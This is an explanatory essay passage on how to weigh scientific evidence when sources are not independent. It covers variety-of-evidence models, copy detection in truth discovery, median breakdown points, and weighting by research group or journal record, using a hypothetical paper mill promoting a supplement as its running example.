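Independence is not always an advantage. The general idea that it helps is known in philosophy as the variety-of-evidence thesis: other things being equal, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. Bovens and Hartmann (2002) found exceptions in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* and developed them further in a 2003 book.

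In their model, a hypothesis makes some observable effect more likely, and an instrument reports whether the effect is there. With probability t the instrument is reliable and always right. Otherwise it answers at random, with probability a of a positive report. Suppose a researcher gets two positive reports about the same effect. Two reports from separate instruments support the hypothesis more than two from one instrument only if

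2 × (1 − t) × (1 − a) < 1

If t and a are both 0.2, the left side is 1.28 and the condition fails. Two positive reports then have a likelihood ratio in favour of the effect of 7.3 if they come from one instrument and 5.1 if they come from two. An instrument that answers at random and is positive only a fifth of the time will rarely give two positives in a row, so the repeated result suggests that the instrument works.

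This reasoning doesn't apply to paper mills, because a mill's second paper is positive for the same reason as its first. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) models unreliable sources as systematically biased instead of random. In this model, fully independent sources always give more support than fully dependent ones. Exceptions return when sources are partially independent, but only where a source is at least 82% likely to be unreliable.

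Claveau and Grenier (2019), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, kept the biased sources and distinguished two kinds of variety. Studies can differ in what might make them unreliable, as when separate teams use separate methods. They can also test different consequences of the hypothesis. In their model, support for the hypothesis always increased when the studies' reliability went from fully shared to fully independent, but testing a second consequence sometimes reduced it.

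In one of their cases, the hypothesis starts with a probability of 50% and the source is 75% likely to be reliable. An unreliable source has a 33% chance of being biased towards positive reports. The predicted effect occurs 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. One positive report raises the hypothesis's probability to 79%. A second positive report from the same source leaves it at 79% if it concerns the same effect, but lowers it to 67% if it concerns a different one. Each effect is uncommon even when the hypothesis is true, so two successes in a row make it more likely that the source is biased, much as editors grow suspicious of a laboratory whose unlikely predictions all succeed. The probability of bias rises from 8% at the start to 39% after one report and 67% after two.

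Testing the second effect gave less support in 28% of the possible combinations of values when the reports shared one source's reliability, and in 18% when their reliability was independent. Nobody knows how often real research has each combination, so these percentages are not probabilities. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb.

The rule looks fairly safe for the supplement. All sixty papers concern the same effect, and in the model, more independence between such sources reduced support only if a source had less than an 18% chance of being reliable. The twelve honest trials alone make up 20% of the papers, which is above that threshold. But in the model, a reliable source is never wrong and an unreliable one is uninformative, and a small honest trial fits neither description. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence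 Thesis*, show that the value of agreement between studies depends on how one models unreliability.

### How shared errors reveal copying

These calculations all assume that the dependence is known. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, tried to infer it from the sources' contents. They studied truth discovery, the problem of finding the correct value when databases disagree and some have copied from others. In their example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Source 1 is correct about all five, while sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3, and source 5 added an error of its own.

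| Researcher | Source 1 (correct) | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
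| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A majority vote gets three of the five wrong. The remedy relies on a question usually having one true answer and many false ones, so two careful sources often agree on the truth but rarely make the same mistake by chance.

In their main test, Dong and colleagues assumed that each source is wrong 20% of the time, that each question has 100 possible false answers, and that a copier takes 80% of its entries from the other source.

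| What two sources do | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Odds of copying multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same true answer | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| Give the same false answer | 0.0004 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Give different answers | 0.36 | 0.072 | 0.2 |

One shared error is worth more than thirty shared truths as evidence of copying. But recognising an error requires knowing the truth, which is what the vote was supposed to find. The algorithm therefore alternates between the two problems:

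1. For each pair of sources, estimate the probability that one depends on the other.
2. Count the votes for each answer, giving less weight to likely copies.
3. Accept the answer with the most votes on each question, and return to the first step until the accepted answers stop changing.

The second step counts the first source for an answer as one full vote. It multiplies each later source's vote by (1 − c·P) once for every source already counted, where P is the probability that the two sources are dependent and c is the share of entries that a copier copies. If three sources agree, with P = 0.4 and c = 0.8 throughout, their votes are 1, 0.68 and 0.46, for a total of 2.14. Language models, by contrast, gave extra weight to a repeated table even when both copies came from the same source.

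In the first round of the example, the algorithm has not yet determined which answers are true. It gives sources 1 and 2 an 87% chance of being dependent because they agree on three researchers, and it gives each pair among sources 3, 4 and 5 a 99% chance. After the discount for dependence, Google leads Washington as Halevy's employer by 1.30 votes to 1.24. The algorithm can now treat the answers shared by sources 1 and 2 as true, so the chance that these two sources are dependent drops to 18%, and Google's lead grows to 1.85 votes against 1.25. The process stops with four of the five answers correct.

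A fuller version also estimates each source's accuracy and gives accurate sources more weight. By the eleventh round, its accuracy estimates are 97% for source 1 and 40% for source 3, and its answer for Carey is correct as well. Without copy detection, weighting by accuracy is counterproductive here, because sources 3 and 4 agree with the majority they helped create and so look the most accurate. In simulations where 80% of sources were copiers, weighting by accuracy alone did worse than a plain majority vote.

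Dong and colleagues tested the method on the author lists that 877 online bookshops gave for 1,263 books. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books.

| Method | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Weighting by accuracy alone | 79% |
| Copy detection alone | 83% |
| Copy detection and accuracy | 87% |
| Both, with credit for similar lists | 89% |

Copy detection clearly helped, although a test of 100 books is too small to settle the smaller differences in the table. A majority vote among the ten most copied shops alone was right only 58% of the time.

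The team also simulated deliberate falsifiers against 25 other sources, five of which were independent. If the falsifiers copied everything from a leader, even 1,000 of them could not establish one false answer. If they copied only half of their entries and filled in the rest at random, six were enough. Four were enough if the leader was perfectly accurate on every other question and the other falsifiers copied 80% of its entries. Dong and colleagues conclude that their models prevent falsification in most cases, but the exceptions are the strategies that a well-informed campaign would choose. A paper mill that reuses a template is more like the falsifiers who copy everything.

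The method needs many comparable facts from each source, but the supplement papers share only one yes-or-no conclusion. With one possible false answer, a shared error multiplies the odds of copying by about 4 instead of 400. The algorithm must also identify the shared answer as wrong, which is difficult when 51 of 60 papers agree. Shared errors in incidental details, such as baseline measurements or the spelling of references, would be stronger evidence of copying because there are many ways to get those details wrong.

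### What a median can withstand

Robust statistics starts from a different question: how much bad data can an estimate withstand if nobody identifies it? In the contamination model, usually credited to the statistician Peter Huber, the observed results are a mixture:

observed results = (1 − ε) × honest results + ε × arbitrary results

Here ε is the share of results that are contaminated, and an adversary may choose those results. The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest contaminated share that lets the adversary move the estimate as far as they like. One sufficiently extreme paper can move an average any distance, so the average's breakdown point is close to zero in a large literature. The median, the middle result when all are put in order, has a breakdown point of one half.

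Below that point, the median can still be biased. If 10% of results are forged and all of them are higher than the honest ones, the median moves to the 56th percentile of the honest results. With 40% forged, it moves to the 83rd.

When coordinated forgeries make up more than half of the results, the median is a forged result. Suppose all forty mill papers on the supplement report an 8-point fall in blood pressure. If the sixty results are sorted by size, the 30th and 31st both come from the mill, whatever the other twenty papers found, so the median is a fall of exactly 8 points. Without coordination, the mill's results might be scattered evenly around zero, and the median could then stay close to zero even though two-thirds of the papers were fabricated.

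No estimator that treats all papers alike can be relied on when more than half of them are fabricated. If forty papers report 8 and twenty report zero, nobody can tell from the numbers alone which group is genuine. Choosing a seed solved the same problem for the copied network in the discussion of Sybil defences, because it added outside information.

Knowing which papers depend on one another also adds such information. Counting the eight survey papers as one study and the mill's output as another leaves 14 studies, of which 5 are positive, or 36%, and the median study now finds no effect. Treating sixty papers as independent honest trials gave odds of 4 × 10²⁰ to 1 in favour of the supplement, whereas treating these 14 studies that way gives about 440 to 1 against it. Counting the mill's output as even one study gives it too much weight, because its papers have a likelihood ratio of 1.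 Removing them leaves 4 positive studies out of 13, or 31%.

All of this presupposes that somebody detected the dependence, and partial detection helps much less:

| What the reader detects about the mill's papers | Studies they count as | Positive share |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 belong together | 1 | 36% |
| They form 5 clusters that look unrelated | 5 | 50% |
| All 40 are related, but with an estimated correlation of only 0.1 | 8.2 | 57% |
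| Only 20 belong together | 21 | 74% |
| Nothing | 40 | 83% |

The last figure is slightly below the original 85% because the survey papers still count as one study.

### Where the correlations come from

The formulas give the effect of a correlation on the evidence, but its size has to come from observation. In Broomell and Budescu's model of how experts come to agree, each expert's opinion is a weighted average of the same set of cues, such as medical tests or past stock prices, plus some random error. Two experts agree more when the cues are correlated, when there are more of them, and when the experts weight them similarly. Correlation between the cues is central. If two experts each rely on a single, different cue, their opinions will still be as correlated as the two cues, apart from random error. Separate research teams with separate methods could be dependent in the same way if their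 measurements share a flaw.

Studies have found high correlations between experts' judgments. Broomell and Budescu report an average of 0.60 among thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine, who forecast its yearly advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. Other studies found 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. By the formula, a correlation of 0.76 would mean that doctors, however many there are, provide no more evidence than 1.3 independent ones.

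That conclusion is too pessimistic, because these are correlations between opinions, and the formula needs correlations between errors. Two excellent doctors agree mostly because both are right. Researchers can measure how much error is shared only once they learn the answer, as with the magazine's sales. On an open scientific question, they have to estimate the correlation between errors from what the papers visibly share, such as authors, laboratories and data.

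## Weighting by independent research groups

Shared authorship is the easiest link between papers to see, so one weighting scheme gives each independent research group a single vote, however many papers it publishes. A group whose papers disagree can split its vote. The effective number of studies is then the number of groups, which assumes that errors are perfectly correlated within a group and uncorrelated between groups. Neither assumption is exactly right, but for honest papers this should usually work better than counting every paper once.

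### Checking claims about drugs and genes

The main evidence for the scheme comes from *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019). They asked whether claims supported by separate teams hold up better than claims supported by overlapping ones. This required thousands of claims in a comparable form and an outside check on each.

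The claims came from the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database, whose curators record what published papers report about chemicals and genes. Each claim consists of a drug, a gene and an effect, such as benzo(a)pyrene decreasing the expression (activity) of the gene SLC22A3. The team kept only claims about increased or decreased expression in human tissue, which left 239,713 claims from 11,754 articles.

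To check the claims, they used LINCS L1000, a programme in which robots exposed cells to thousands of substances and recorded how gene expression changed. The team combined the results for each pair of drug and gene into one score, whose sign shows whether expression rose or fell. They counted a claim as replicated if the sign matched the direction reported in the literature.

The two sources shared 51,292 claims. The published direction matched the robots' result for 55.6% of them, compared with 50.3% when the team shuffled the scores at random. For 21,181 claims, the robots' results were consistent across cell types, doses and durations, and 60.4% of these matched. The rest of the analysis uses only this group.

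The best-supported claims had about seven confirming papers each and matched 45.5% more often than chance, or roughly three times in four instead of one in two. Claims with low support, which nearly always had only one confirming paper, matched 19% more often than chance. The number of confirming papers therefore helped predict whether a claim matched in this literature, and the team could ask whether it also mattered who had written them.

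### An independence score worked by hand

For every pair of papers supporting a claim, Danchev and colleagues divided the number of shared authors by the number of different authors on the two papers together. This overlap, called the Jaccard coefficient, runs from 0 for no shared authors to 1 for identical lists. The independence score is then

independence = (number of pairs − sum of overlaps) / number of pairs

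With n papers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Take four invented papers:

| Paper | Authors |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ahn, Berg, Costa, Diaz |
| 2 | Ahn, Berg, Costa, Evers |
| 3 | Ahn, Fox, Gruber |
| 4 | Hall, Ito, Jung |

Papers 1 and 2 share three of five authors, an overlap of 0.6. Paper 3 shares one of six authors with paper 1 and one of six with paper 2, an overlap of 0.167 with each. Paper 4 shares no authors with the others. The overlaps sum to 0.933 over six pairs, so the score is (6 − 0.933)/6, or 0.84.

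The team calculated the same score for methods, using a vocabulary of 3,074 technical terms, and for references, using the earlier papers that both papers cite. They also used the Gini coefficient to measure how centralised each claim's community was. It is zero when every author has written the same number of papers on the claim and rises as a few authors write a larger share of them.

A score of 0.84 seems too high when Ahn is an author on three out of four of the papers. The formula gives inflated scores when a laboratory head publishes with changing junior colleagues. Suppose one head writes ten papers, each with five new co-authors. Every pair of papers has an overlap of 1/11, and the score is 0.91. The Gini coefficient barely helps, because it is 0.15, close to the 0.12 in the team's own example of a decentralised community. A voting scheme would do better to treat all ten papers as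 one group's work.

### How much separate teams matter

The team compared these scores with replication outcomes for 2,493 claims, each supported by several papers. An odds ratio above 1 means that claims with more of a feature replicated more often.

| Feature of a claim's supporting papers | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent authors | 6.31 | 4.07 to 9.79 |
| Independent methods | 6.30 | 3.44 to 11.53 |
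| Independent references | 5.53 | 2.58 to 11.84 |
| Centralised community | 0.36 | 0.27 to 0.48 |

These ratios compare the highest value in the data with the lowest, so the difference between two typical claims is much smaller. The features also overlap. When the team put them all in one model, centralisation and the amount of support largely accounted for the effects of the other features. The data therefore can't show whether shared authors, shared methods or shared reading causes the harm.

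They also found that, among widely supported claims, those from decentralised communities had about a 45% higher predicted probability of replicating than those from centralised ones. A widely supported claim that only a centralised community had studied was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper. If that is right, several papers from one circle of collaborators should together count as roughly one vote.

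Pairs of papers with an author in common also reported the same direction of effect 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for pairs from separate teams. Claims from overlapping teams replicated less often, so some of that agreement must come from something other than the claims being correct.

The blog post *Will decentralised collaboration increase the robustness of scientific findings in biomedical research?* suggests another explanation, that outside laboratories may prefer to study results that generalise. Claims would then attract independent groups because they are sound. One of the team's own figures fits this explanation. The first papers on claims that later gained high support already matched the robots' results 72% of the time, compared with 60% for claims that stayed with one paper.

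Evans replied that outside laboratories can't know in advance which claims are right, and that laboratories are more likely to hold back results that contradict their own. Danchev added that if outsiders had just skipped the unreliable results, the papers they skipped should conflict with one another, and they rarely do. This answer is reasonable but not decisive, because a laboratory that always uses the same cells could get the same unrepresentative result every time. The team accepts that it found an association and not a cause.

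If independence is associated with soundness, a reader can give more weight to papers from independent groups without knowing which causes the other, as long as nobody exploits the association. But if independence is only a signal, a forger who imitates it gets the extra weight for unsound papers.

The robots' data are imperfect too. According to the appendix to *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, the programme measured 978 genes directly and inferred the activity of 9,196 others. Random errors in these data would tend to hide a difference between centralised and decentralised communities, so they are unlikely to explain why the study found one.

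### Later evidence from other fields

Two studies from 2026 offer less direct evidence for the same point. *Replication Studies* (2026) classified 86 published replications. Of the 60 by independent teams, 43.3% reported results consistent with the original and 23.3% reported inconsistent ones. Of the 26 that shared an author with the original, 57.7% were consistent and only one was inconsistent. In *Revisiting the Replication Study Design Used in Computing Education Research*, Garcia, Lovellette and colleagues (2026) found 63 replications among 2,516 papers from 2019 to 2025, with more authors repeating their own work than in an earlier review. If authors confirm their own results more often than outsiders do, such a shift could raise a field's apparent success rate without making its findings any better.

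*Replication Studies* had no outside check like the robots' experiments. Original authors may confirm their own results because they are biased, or because they know how to run the experiment properly. The counts are also small, and authors may choose to repeat different kinds of studies than outsiders do.

*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) avoids the problem of who repeats a study. A multiverse analysis reruns a study under many defensible choices of method to see how often the conclusion holds. The claims here rested on natural experiments, which are outside events, such as a change in the law, that researchers use in place of a controlled trial. Claims were less robust when their authors had written more papers on the same experiments. Each one-unit increase in this repeat-author count went with a fall of 3.8 percentage points in the share of results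 that supported the claim. How heavily the field as a whole used an experiment made no difference on average, which suggests that who reuses an experiment matters more than how often it is reused.

### Deciding who belongs to one group

Weighting by group requires a rule for sorting papers into groups. The strictest rule puts two papers together if they share any author. In the four-paper example, it gives two groups, one of which contains all three of Ahn's papers. This rule can also group too many papers together, because a researcher who moves to a new laboratory joins the old and new laboratories into a single group. A looser rule, which puts two papers together only if more than half their authors are the same, gives three groups and counts Ahn's third paper as independent.

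Either rule depends on recognising the same person in two papers, and names don't reliably identify people. Danchev and colleagues matched authors by last name and initials. They argue that false matches were very unlikely, because they compared only people who had written about the same claim. Each claim's community had an average of 23.5 authors, or about 265 pairs. If two different people had a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing a surname and initials, the expected number of false matches in a community that size would be 0.03.

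Larger literatures produce more false matches. Sixty papers with the study's average of 6.4 authors would have about 384 names, or about 73,500 pairs of names, and the same chance per pair would produce about seven false matches. Each could merge two unrelated groups, and most would occur in countries where a few surnames are very common. Matching by name can also miss a real link if an author changes their name after marrying or a journal drops a middle initial. This splits one group into two and gives it an extra vote.

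Many journals now ask authors for an ORCID, a permanent identifier that researchers register for themselves. It helps distinguish people with the same name, but registering one doesn't prove who somebody is, let alone that they did the work.

### Forty customers with forty votes

The supplement's genuine trials come from eight groups, two of which reported positive results. Another eight groups analysed the survey. The mill sold its papers to 40 unconnected author teams, so a reader who goes by author lists would count the mill as 40 independent groups.

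| How the reader counts | Votes | Positive votes | Positive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per paper | 60 | 51 | 85% |
| One vote per author group | 56 | 50 | 89% |
| The same, with the mill recognised as one group | 17 | 11 | 65% |
| The same, with the survey analyses also merged | 10 | 4 | 40% |

In this example, counting groups gives a worse estimate than counting papers. The null side loses three votes because some honest groups published more than one null trial, and the positive side loses one. The scheme penalises laboratories for following up their own work, while the mill loses no votes.

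Recognising the mill as one group lowers the positive share to 65%. A reader who recognises only some of the connections, and so sorts the mill's papers into k groups, gets a positive share of (10 + k)/(16 + k). k must be less than 24 for this share to be below the 85% that comes from simply counting papers.

The independence score fails in the same way. Suppose that papers from the same group have identical author lists, and that the two null groups that cite each other wrote two papers each. The nine null papers then score 0.92 and the 51 positive papers score 0.999, so the false claim appears to have more independent support. Overlap in methods or references might expose a paper mill that reuses a template, but genuine blood-pressure trials also have similar methods and references.

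This is the Sybil attack in its original form, in which one entity (the mill) operates behind many identities (the author teams). Team independence was informative among the drug and gene papers because a separate team normally meant a separate experiment. A mill sells papers to separate teams that have not run separate experiments.

### What an author's name costs

Authorship of a research paper is cheap to buy. For *How easy is it to buy a research paper* (September 2026), journalists at ERR, Estonia's public broadcaster, asked seven sellers about authorship on behalf of an invented computer scientist. Five answered within half an hour. The offers ranged from $200, for a paper on fisheries, to $800, for a paper that would supposedly appear within 20 days. The journalists stopped before buying anything, so they did not find out whether the journals would have published the papers.

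Douceur's resource tests require an attacker to commit resources to each extra identity, but a paper mill's customers pay it to use their identities. At the prices ERR found, selling one author slot on each of the forty supplement papers would bring in between $8,000 and $32,000. A campaign meant only to promote the conclusion could give the slots away.

Sellers also approach researchers who haven't asked. Retraction Watch's *A company named Springer that isn’t the publisher is offering authorship* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Richard Fateman received an unexpected email offering co-authorship of articles intended for prestigious journals.

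ERR describes another way that paper mills can create false agreement: they reword a little-known or foreign-language paper and sell it under new names. Lauri Laanisto, an ecologist at the Estonian University of Life Sciences, found that somebody had submitted one of his studies this way. The supposed author didn't appear on the website of the Chinese university named in the manuscript. The editor noticed only because he had recently seen Laanisto present the same results. If the journal had published the copy, a reader would have seen two teams with no authors in common reaching the same finding.

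Publishers can rarely prove that somebody bought authorship, because the deal is private and leaves no trace in the text. Anton Sokolov, a doctoral student whose work on retractions ERR News reported, found authorship violations in fewer than 2% of nearly 15,000 retraction records in computer science. He proposes that every author sign their contribution digitally, as Estonians already sign contracts with their identity cards, but nobody has put this into practice yet.

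Signatures would prevent invented authors and the use of real people's names without their consent, and would resolve ambiguous names. But all forty teams in the supplement example would sign willingly, since they paid to be listed as authors. Il Foglio's *The market for scientific authorship. What are ‘paper mills’?* (2026) points out that a byline should certify a substantial contribution and a share of responsibility for the paper. An identity check can't establish the contribution. To merge the mill's papers, a reader needs to know who produced them, and signatures don't show that.

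Investigators sometimes expose the seller, and a reader can then count its papers as the work of one group. McIntosh (2026), in *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research*, studied nearly 2,000 publications from an authorship-for-sale network identified in August 2022. Clinical guidelines had cited 12 of them, and policy documents had cited 57. Of the 278 authors McIntosh traced, over 90% continued to publish after the exposure, and 23% had a link to a grant. Weighting by group has no obvious rule for their later papers. Counting them all as the seller's would discount people who went on to do real research, while counting each author as independent would ignore the past purchase. McIntosh recommends that funders examine authorship and network structure alongside citation counts, which at least treats a past purchase as a reason to look more closely.

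### Honest groups that the scheme misjudges

A large collaboration gets the same vote as a small laboratory. If one of the null trials on the supplement had involved twenty hospitals and more patients than all the others combined, it would still count as one vote in 56. *Centralized "big science" communities more likely generate non-replicable results*, the 2018 preprint of the drug and gene study, acknowledges that some claims can only be explored through massive, integrated collaboration, such as the Human Genome Project and the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO. Giving groups more weight for larger or more precise studies would correct this equal treatment, but a forger can make up any sample size.

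Separate groups can also depend on one another in ways that author lists don't reveal. The eight survey analyses have no author in common, so they still count as eight votes even when the reader has recognised the paper mill behind them. Other groups may rely on the same faulty instrument or the same company's money. Danchev and colleagues' scores for methods and references would capture some of this dependence, but the team didn't score funders or datasets.

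Small fields may have too few groups to count. Of the drug and gene claims, 89% had support from only one article, which makes an independence score impossible, and another 8% had support from two. If one professor trained everyone in a specialty, a strict rule on shared authors could reduce the whole field to a single vote, which a paper mill could outvote with two papers.

Weighting by research group ignores the strength of each group's evidence, so a careless experiment counts as much as a decisive one. Even with perfect grouping and no forgery, several laboratories that are wrong outvote one that is correct. In the 1920s, this method would have given Bretz one vote, however much evidence he collected in eastern Washington, and most other geologists would have voted against him. Low support is a weak reason to dismiss a claim, since even single-paper claims about drugs and genes are correct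 more often than chance would predict.

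## Weighting by the record of journals and authors

Most of the drug and gene claims had only one supporting paper, so there are no separate groups to count. A reader who knows nothing else about such a paper can still weight it by the track records of its journal and authors, much as language models gave more weight to documents credited to prestigious institutions.

The best-known record is the impact factor, roughly the average number of citations that a journal's recent articles receive in a year. Databases such as Scopus and the Web of Science index only some journals and occasionally drop one. Watchdogs list predatory journals, which accept manuscripts without any quality control, and other organizations rate how much a journal's policies promote transparency. Journals and authors also have histories of retractions. These records are easy to look up, but they are useful only if they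 predict whether a paper is sound.

### Prestige and reliability

In *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability*, Brembs (2018) reviewed the evidence on impact factors. He set retractions aside because they cover about 0.05% of the literature and depend on how hard people look for errors, and instead compared the quality of unretracted papers.

| Field | Measure | Result in higher-ranked journals |
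|---|---|---|
| Crystallography | Quality of molecular models | Significantly below average in five top journals |
| Psychiatric genetics (81 studies) | Overestimation of effects | More overestimation, with smaller samples |
| Neuroscience (650 studies) | Statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect | No relation |
| Animal experiments (2,671 papers) | Reporting of random assignment | Less reporting |
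| Genomics | Gene names garbled by spreadsheet software | More errors |
| Medicine (four reviews of journals) | Criteria for good clinical evidence | Better in two, no relation in two |
| Biomedicine | Duplicated images | Fewer duplications |

Brembs concludes that reliability doesn't depend on the journal, and that it may even fall as prestige rises. This seems about right for honest research. But most of his measures concern carelessness or weak design, so they don't show whether prestigious journals keep out fabricated papers. These journals did better on image duplication, the measure closest to fabrication. Brembs discounts that result because it conflicts with their higher rate of retractions for fraud, although he had already called retraction data "rather useless" for comparing journals. The cancer screen also flagged a smaller share of recent papers in the top tenth of journals,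 though still more than 10%, so prestigious journals seem to keep out some mill papers but not many.

Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, used software to check the p-values in 45,144 behavioural and brain science articles by recalculating them from the articles' other statistics. In 12.6% of the articles, at least one error changed whether a result counted as significant. These errors fell from about 4 per 100 tests in the journals with the lowest impact factors to just under 2 in those with the highest, and most of the drop came below an impact factor of 2. (Brembs cites a study of 18 journals that found the opposite.) The statistical evidence itself was slightly weaker in high-impact journals. Among 190 replication attempts, studies from journals with higher impact factors replicated less often, but the data barely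 favoured this relation over none.

Selective journals could in principle do better. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) shows that stricter statistical thresholds for publication would raise replicability by favouring studies with more power. High-impact journals don't seem to select this way. Dougherty and Horne found that the significant p-values in these journals tended to be closer to the 0.05 cutoff, perhaps because their editors look for surprising results.

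*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* provides the most informative recent evidence. Among papers that used the same natural experiment, the share of reanalyses in which a claim held up was 8 percentage points lower for journals outside two standard lists than for top journals. The median test statistic was also 0.43 lower, but this gap shrank to 0.04 after controlling for other features of the papers, such as the strength of the published result and whether data or code were available. The journal's name was therefore informative on its own but added almost nothing for a reader who had looked at the paper.

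The same study gives some reason to give more weight to a paper's own openness than to its journal's openness policies. Other things equal, the share of reanalyses in which a claim held up was 17 percentage points higher when the AI agents could find the authors' data or code, though they found such materials for only 20 papers. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), the TOP Factor reports how far a journal promotes transparency and reproducibility. Such ratings describe the journal's policy rather than what a given author did.

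Impact factors are only a rough guide to prestige. *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (2026) reports that scholars preferred the journal with the higher impact factor in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure was 71% in biology and 54% in history.

### How mills get into respectable journals

A paper mill that recruits an editor can get its papers accepted without deceiving the journal. Richardson and colleagues studied *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that names the editor who handled each article. The journal had retracted 702 of its 276,956 articles. For each of 18,329 editors, the team calculated how many later-retracted articles the editor would be expected to accept by chance, given the years they worked. They did the same for articles that drew comments on PubPeer, a website where readers mostly report problems, and for authors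 whose papers went to suspicious editors unusually often.

They flagged 45 *PLOS ONE* editors, 0.25% of the total, who had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of the retracted ones. The journal retracted about 6% of the articles these editors handled, compared with about 0.2% of the rest. Twenty-five of the 45 had also written articles that the journal retracted. One tight group, who served between 2020 and 2023, sent most of their own submissions to one another, and the journal has retracted more than half of the articles they accepted.

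This evidence is partly circular. The retraction notices for that group cited concerns about authorship, competing interests and peer review, so the journal may have found the papers by investigating the editors. The 6% therefore overstates how well an editor's past would predict the fate of a new paper. Even so, the handling editor looks like a better basis for a weight than the journal. The team found the same pattern at Hindawi, where they flagged 53 editors across ten of its roughly 250 journals. However, few journals publish the editor's name in a form that software can collect.

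Joelving (2024) reported in *Paper trail*, an article in *Science*, that firms selling fake papers had taken to bribing journal editors. According to George Washington University's summary, *Paper Mills Are Bribing Journal Editors as Retractions Soar*, Nicholas Wise, a fluid dynamics researcher at Cambridge, found Facebook posts in which a Chinese paper mill offered editors money to accept papers. Further investigation found payments of up to $20,000 and a list of more than 50 editors who had supposedly signed on. At the prices that Estonian journalists found, a mill could cover the largest payment by selling 25 to 100 author slots.

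A paper mill can also take over the editorial process of a once-legitimate journal, which is then called a hijacked journal. By July 2025, the checker described in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025) listed more than 300 hijacked journals. Richardson and colleagues suspected hijacking in 17 of the 188 journals that the broker ARDA had offered its customers. Many articles in ARDA's journals had nothing to do with the journal's subject, such as one on roasting hazelnuts in a journal about HIV care. In the five journals the team checked closely, between 34% and 98.7% of articles were out of scope. A reader could easily check for this, but a mill could just as easily start matching papers to journals.

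### Delistings and blacklists

Being dropped from an index is strong evidence against a journal, since Scopus dropped ARDA's journals about 60 times as often as journals in general. But indexes delist too few journals to clean up the literature. Richardson (2025), in *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise*, puts the number at fewer than 100 per index per year, while the Web of Science alone ranks more than 22,000 journals. He estimates that fewer than 10% of paper mill products will ever be in a delisted journal. If that held for the supplement, excluding delisted journals would remove at most four of the mill's forty papers and lower support from 85% to 84%.

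Lists of predatory and hijacked journals have the same weakness, since they can only include journals that somebody has already caught. They also work better for journals that are bad throughout than for journals with a few bad editors. Putting *PLOS ONE* on such a list because of 45 editors would exclude more than 270,000 articles that those editors never handled.

### What a retraction rate measures

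A journal's retraction rate has two components:

retraction rate = share of papers that are fabricated × share of those that the publisher finds and retracts

Giving more weight to journals with lower retraction rates can favour journals with more fabricated papers. Suppose 5% of a careful journal's papers are fabricated and it retracts 60% of those, while 20% of a lax journal's papers are fabricated and it retracts 5% of those. The careful journal retracts 3% of its papers and the lax journal retracts 1%, but about 2% of the careful journal's remaining papers are fabricated, compared with 19% of the lax journal's.

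Real differences between journals are at least this large. For two topics in RNA biology that attract paper mills, Richardson and colleagues found retraction rates above 10% in some journals and close to zero in others. A low rate may only mean that nobody checked, so the Retraction Watch headline *Elsevier retracts the least and reinstates the most, new analysis finds* is ambiguous.

Sometimes a journal's diligence is easy to see. In *RSC Advances Editorial* (2021), the journal announced 68 retractions after its manuscript software had linked many papers by different authors, and it explained how it had investigated them. But *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* cites a 2023 study which found that journals had corrected only 21.5% of more than 17,000 publications reported on PubPeer.

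The retraction of some 11,000 Hindawi papers shows both components. Wiley, Hindawi's owner, announced the first batch of about 500 in September 2022. Much of the manipulation took place in special issues, which are run by guest editors. Retraction Watch found that a professor had used a former student's identity and email account to edit special issues of two journals. According to Retraction Watch's *Wiley to stop using Hindawi name amid $18 million revenue decline* (2023), the Web of Science dropped 19 Hindawi journals and Wiley closed four that it called "heavily compromised by paper mills". According to UKSG (2024), Wiley was closing 19 more journals by May 2024, though it blamed those closures on low submissions and other factors.

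Many of these journals were clearly compromised. But *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* also describes the 2023 retractions as the largest corrective action by any academic publisher and as a warning about how much flawed work remains elsewhere. Retraction Watch's *Wiley journal retracts over 200 more papers* supports this warning, since that journal never belonged to Hindawi. A Hindawi paper that survived the investigation may now be more trustworthy than a similar paper from a publisher that did not investigate.

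Authors' retraction records are even harder to interpret. If each paper has a 0.1% chance of retraction, an author of 50 papers has a 5% chance of at least one, and an author of 500 has a 39% chance. EASE's *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (2025) summarises a study in which 3.3% of the scientists most cited over their whole careers had at least one retraction. The figure was 66.7% in Senegal and 28.6% in Ecuador, but those percentages could come from as few as two scientists out of three and two out of seven. Some retractions don't involve misconduct, and some listed for an author belong to someone else with the same name.

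### Reputation that is bought and spent

An online seller can earn a good rating through many small honest sales and then use it to cheat on a large one. The designers of SumUp refused to give credit for good votes because they feared this kind of attack. A journal's good record can be exploited in the same way, often by people who did not earn it.

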